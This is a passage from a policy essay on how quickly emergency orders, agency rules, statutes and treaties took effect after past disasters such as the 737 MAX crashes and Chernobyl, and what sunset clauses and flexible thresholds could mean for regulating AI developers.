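| Emergency order | About a day (Anthropic's models); three days after the second crash (737 MAX) | The agency, or a court |
| Agency rule | 17 months to adoption (US reactor emergency plans); 72 months (US well-control rule) | The agency, through a new rule-making |
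| Statute | 5 weeks to enactment (US rail safety); 58 months (Building Safety Act) | The legislature |
| Treaty | 6 months (notice of nuclear accidents); more than 10 years (Convention on Nuclear Safety) | Each government, by withdrawing |

The measures that take effect soonest are generally also the easiest to end. The notification treaty took effect early and is not easy to end, but it only requires governments to tell each other about accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their reactors, came into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl.

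A government can use faster measures, such as emergency orders, to gain time for slower ones, such as laws. This can backfire by making a law seem unnecessary, as the NRC's licensing pause probably did in 1979. The grounding of the MAX did less to relieve the pressure on Congress, perhaps because it lasted until Boeing had fixed the aircraft and satisfied the regulator. An emergency order on AI would be more useful if it stated what the developer had to prove before the order ended. The June export order does not seem to have left a permanent rule.

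### Reviews and expiry dates

Sunset clauses are the usual safeguard against hasty laws, but whether a law then lapses depends on who wants it renewed. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions an expiry date. The security agencies argued for keeping them, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent. Congress had also set a ten-year limit on its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons. The gun lobby opposed renewal, and the ban lapsed in 2004.

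A restriction on AI companies would be more like the weapons ban. A technical threshold would also go out of date within the five or six years that Romano suggests, since at METR's rate the horizon would double more than sixteen times in five years. A two-year limit would fit the technology better, but the renewal vote would then come just as newspaper coverage was running out, while the companies were still paying attention.

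One solution is to make the institutions permanent and let only the technical details expire. The regulator, the duty to report and the power to investigate would have no end date, but the regulator would have to revise the thresholds every year. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar, including a way to replace a measure, such as computing power, when it stops being a good guide to risk. The European Union had to do some of this while it was still negotiating the AI Act. The April 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them before the act passed in 2024, and let the European Commission change the computing threshold for the strictest duties without a new act.

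Flexible rules are easier to weaken, however. The well-control rule, for example, changed with each administration. Legislators could let the regulator tighten a threshold alone but require a vote to loosen it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a similar provision. Its members can vote to speed up cuts in a listed chemical, and the vote binds all of them without a new treaty to ratify. But a mistaken rule would then be hard to relax, which is what critics of hasty laws fear most.

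Congress could also put the expiry date on something the companies want, as it did with the nuclear industry's limit on liability. For example, the first version of the FRONTIER Act could have ended the companies' protection from new state laws after three years.

### Where the analogy fails

An aviation regulator can ground a model of aircraft because it knows where every one is. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service in March 2019, and each needed official permission to fly. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers even faster, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and alter the files. Restrictions on open-weight models therefore have to come before release, when there may not yet have been an accident to justify them.

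Only Boeing built the 737 MAX, whereas several companies build AI models of similar ability. If a regulator issues an order against one developer, its customers may switch to a rival whose model has the same weakness, and if a national law restricts the whole industry, they may switch to a foreign provider. Reactor accidents raised a milder version of this problem, since a country that closed its plants could import nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

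The cause of an AI accident may also be harder to establish. Crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, while an AI developer may hold the only useful evidence and can decide how much of it to keep. Even with the logs, experts may disagree about whether to blame the model, its instructions or the people running it. But the difference from earlier disasters is smaller than this suggests, since engineers took six years to find strong evidence that the core at Three Mile Island had melted.

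Commercial demand may be the most important difference. Italy hardly depended on its reactors, and American utilities already had spare capacity when they stopped ordering new reactors. AI companies have eager customers and investors, and governments want the technology for themselves. The MAX is the closest match because airlines badly wanted it back. Its grounding ended after 20 months, but closer supervision of its manufacturer remained.
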